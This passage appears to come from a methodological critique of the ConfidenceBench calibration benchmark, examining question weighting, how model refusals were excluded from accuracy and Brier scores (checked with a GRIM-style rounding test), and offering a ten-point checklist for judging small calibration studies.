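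Because each category has 50 questions, a quarter of the total score comes from questions nobody could answer. Few users ask that many. Suppose one model is perfectly calibrated on the unknowable questions and scores 0.100 on the rest, while another always states 60% on the unknowable ones and scores 0.070 on the rest. Their expected totals depend on the mix:

| Share of unknowable questions | Calibrated on unknowable questions | Overconfident on unknowable questions |
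|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.122 | 0.130 |
| 5% | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The ranking reverses even though neither model has changed. Equal weights are reasonable for a diagnostic test that covers several different weaknesses, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe the set as compact and targeted. They caution that the results may not carry over to other subjects, languages, long answers or conversations with several turns. The total is best read as a score on this mix of questions. The paper's chart of Brier scores by category is more useful for judging where a model fails, but it covers only selected models.

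### How the study counted refusals

The paper's text and the note on its results table appear to differ on how refusals affect the scores. According to the note, the number of responses excludes refusals. GPT-5 Nano has 488 responses out of a possible 600, so it refused 112 times (18.7%), the highest rate of any model.

An arithmetic check shows how the study calculated accuracy. An average of whole numbers can take only certain values for a given sample size, so some reported averages are impossible. Brown and Heathers (2016) introduced this check in *The GRIM test* to find errors in psychology papers. About half of the 71 articles they could test had at least one impossible average.

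If ConfidenceBench had counted refusals as wrong answers, every model's accuracy would be a whole number divided by 600. Such a fraction, rounded to three decimals, never ends in 1, 4, 6 or 9. The accuracies of all eight models without refusals fit this pattern, but those of five of the seven models with refusals do not (0.766, 0.721, 0.749, 0.694 and 0.606). ConfidenceBench must therefore have left refusals out of its accuracy calculation. The check does not work for Brier scores, which are not averages of whole numbers, but ConfidenceBench probably left refusals out of those too.

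How refusals are scored affects the ranking. GPT-5 Nano's score of 0.133 puts it sixth among the models. If that score leaves out refusals, counting every model's refusals as wrong answers with 0% confidence would lower Nano's score to 0.108 and move it up to third. Treating each refusal as a guess at 25% would raise the score to 0.143 and move Nano down to seventh.

Leaving refusals out also changes the mix of questions. Most refusals by the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models were on word-lookup questions. If all 112 of Nano's refusals were in that category, only 38 of its 150 word-lookup responses would remain, and the category would make up 8% of its scored responses instead of 25%. Models that never refused, such as Opus 4.6, were scored on the full mix.

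### Questions to ask about any small calibration study

ConfidenceBench reports more about its uncertainty than most benchmarks do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that statistical testing was rare. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). ffrench-Constant and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the questions private limits outside checks, and they publish their prompt, scoring rules and combined results in full. Most of the calculations above need only those published figures, and a reader can repeat them for another paper by asking:

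1. How many different questions are there, once repeated runs, paraphrases and questions from the same source are set aside?
2. Who chose the questions, from what population, and can a model guess the answers from the options?
3. Do the error bars include the choice of questions? If not, $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ gives a standard error for an accuracy of $a$, and $\sqrt{b(1-b)/n}$ an upper limit for a Brier score of $b$.
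4. Does a claim about calibration rest on a measure of calibration, with a signed gap to show the direction of the error?
5. How does each ECE compare with its chance level for that number of answers and bins?
6. Does a claimed lead come with an interval for the paired difference, and how many other pairs could the researchers have picked?
7. How many questions are in each category, and would other reasonable weights change the conclusion?
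8. How many responses are missing, in which categories, and what happens to the ranking if they are scored differently?
9. How many people make up the human baseline, what could they look up, and had any of them seen the questions before?
10. Can readers get the confidence and the mark for every question, even if the text stays private?
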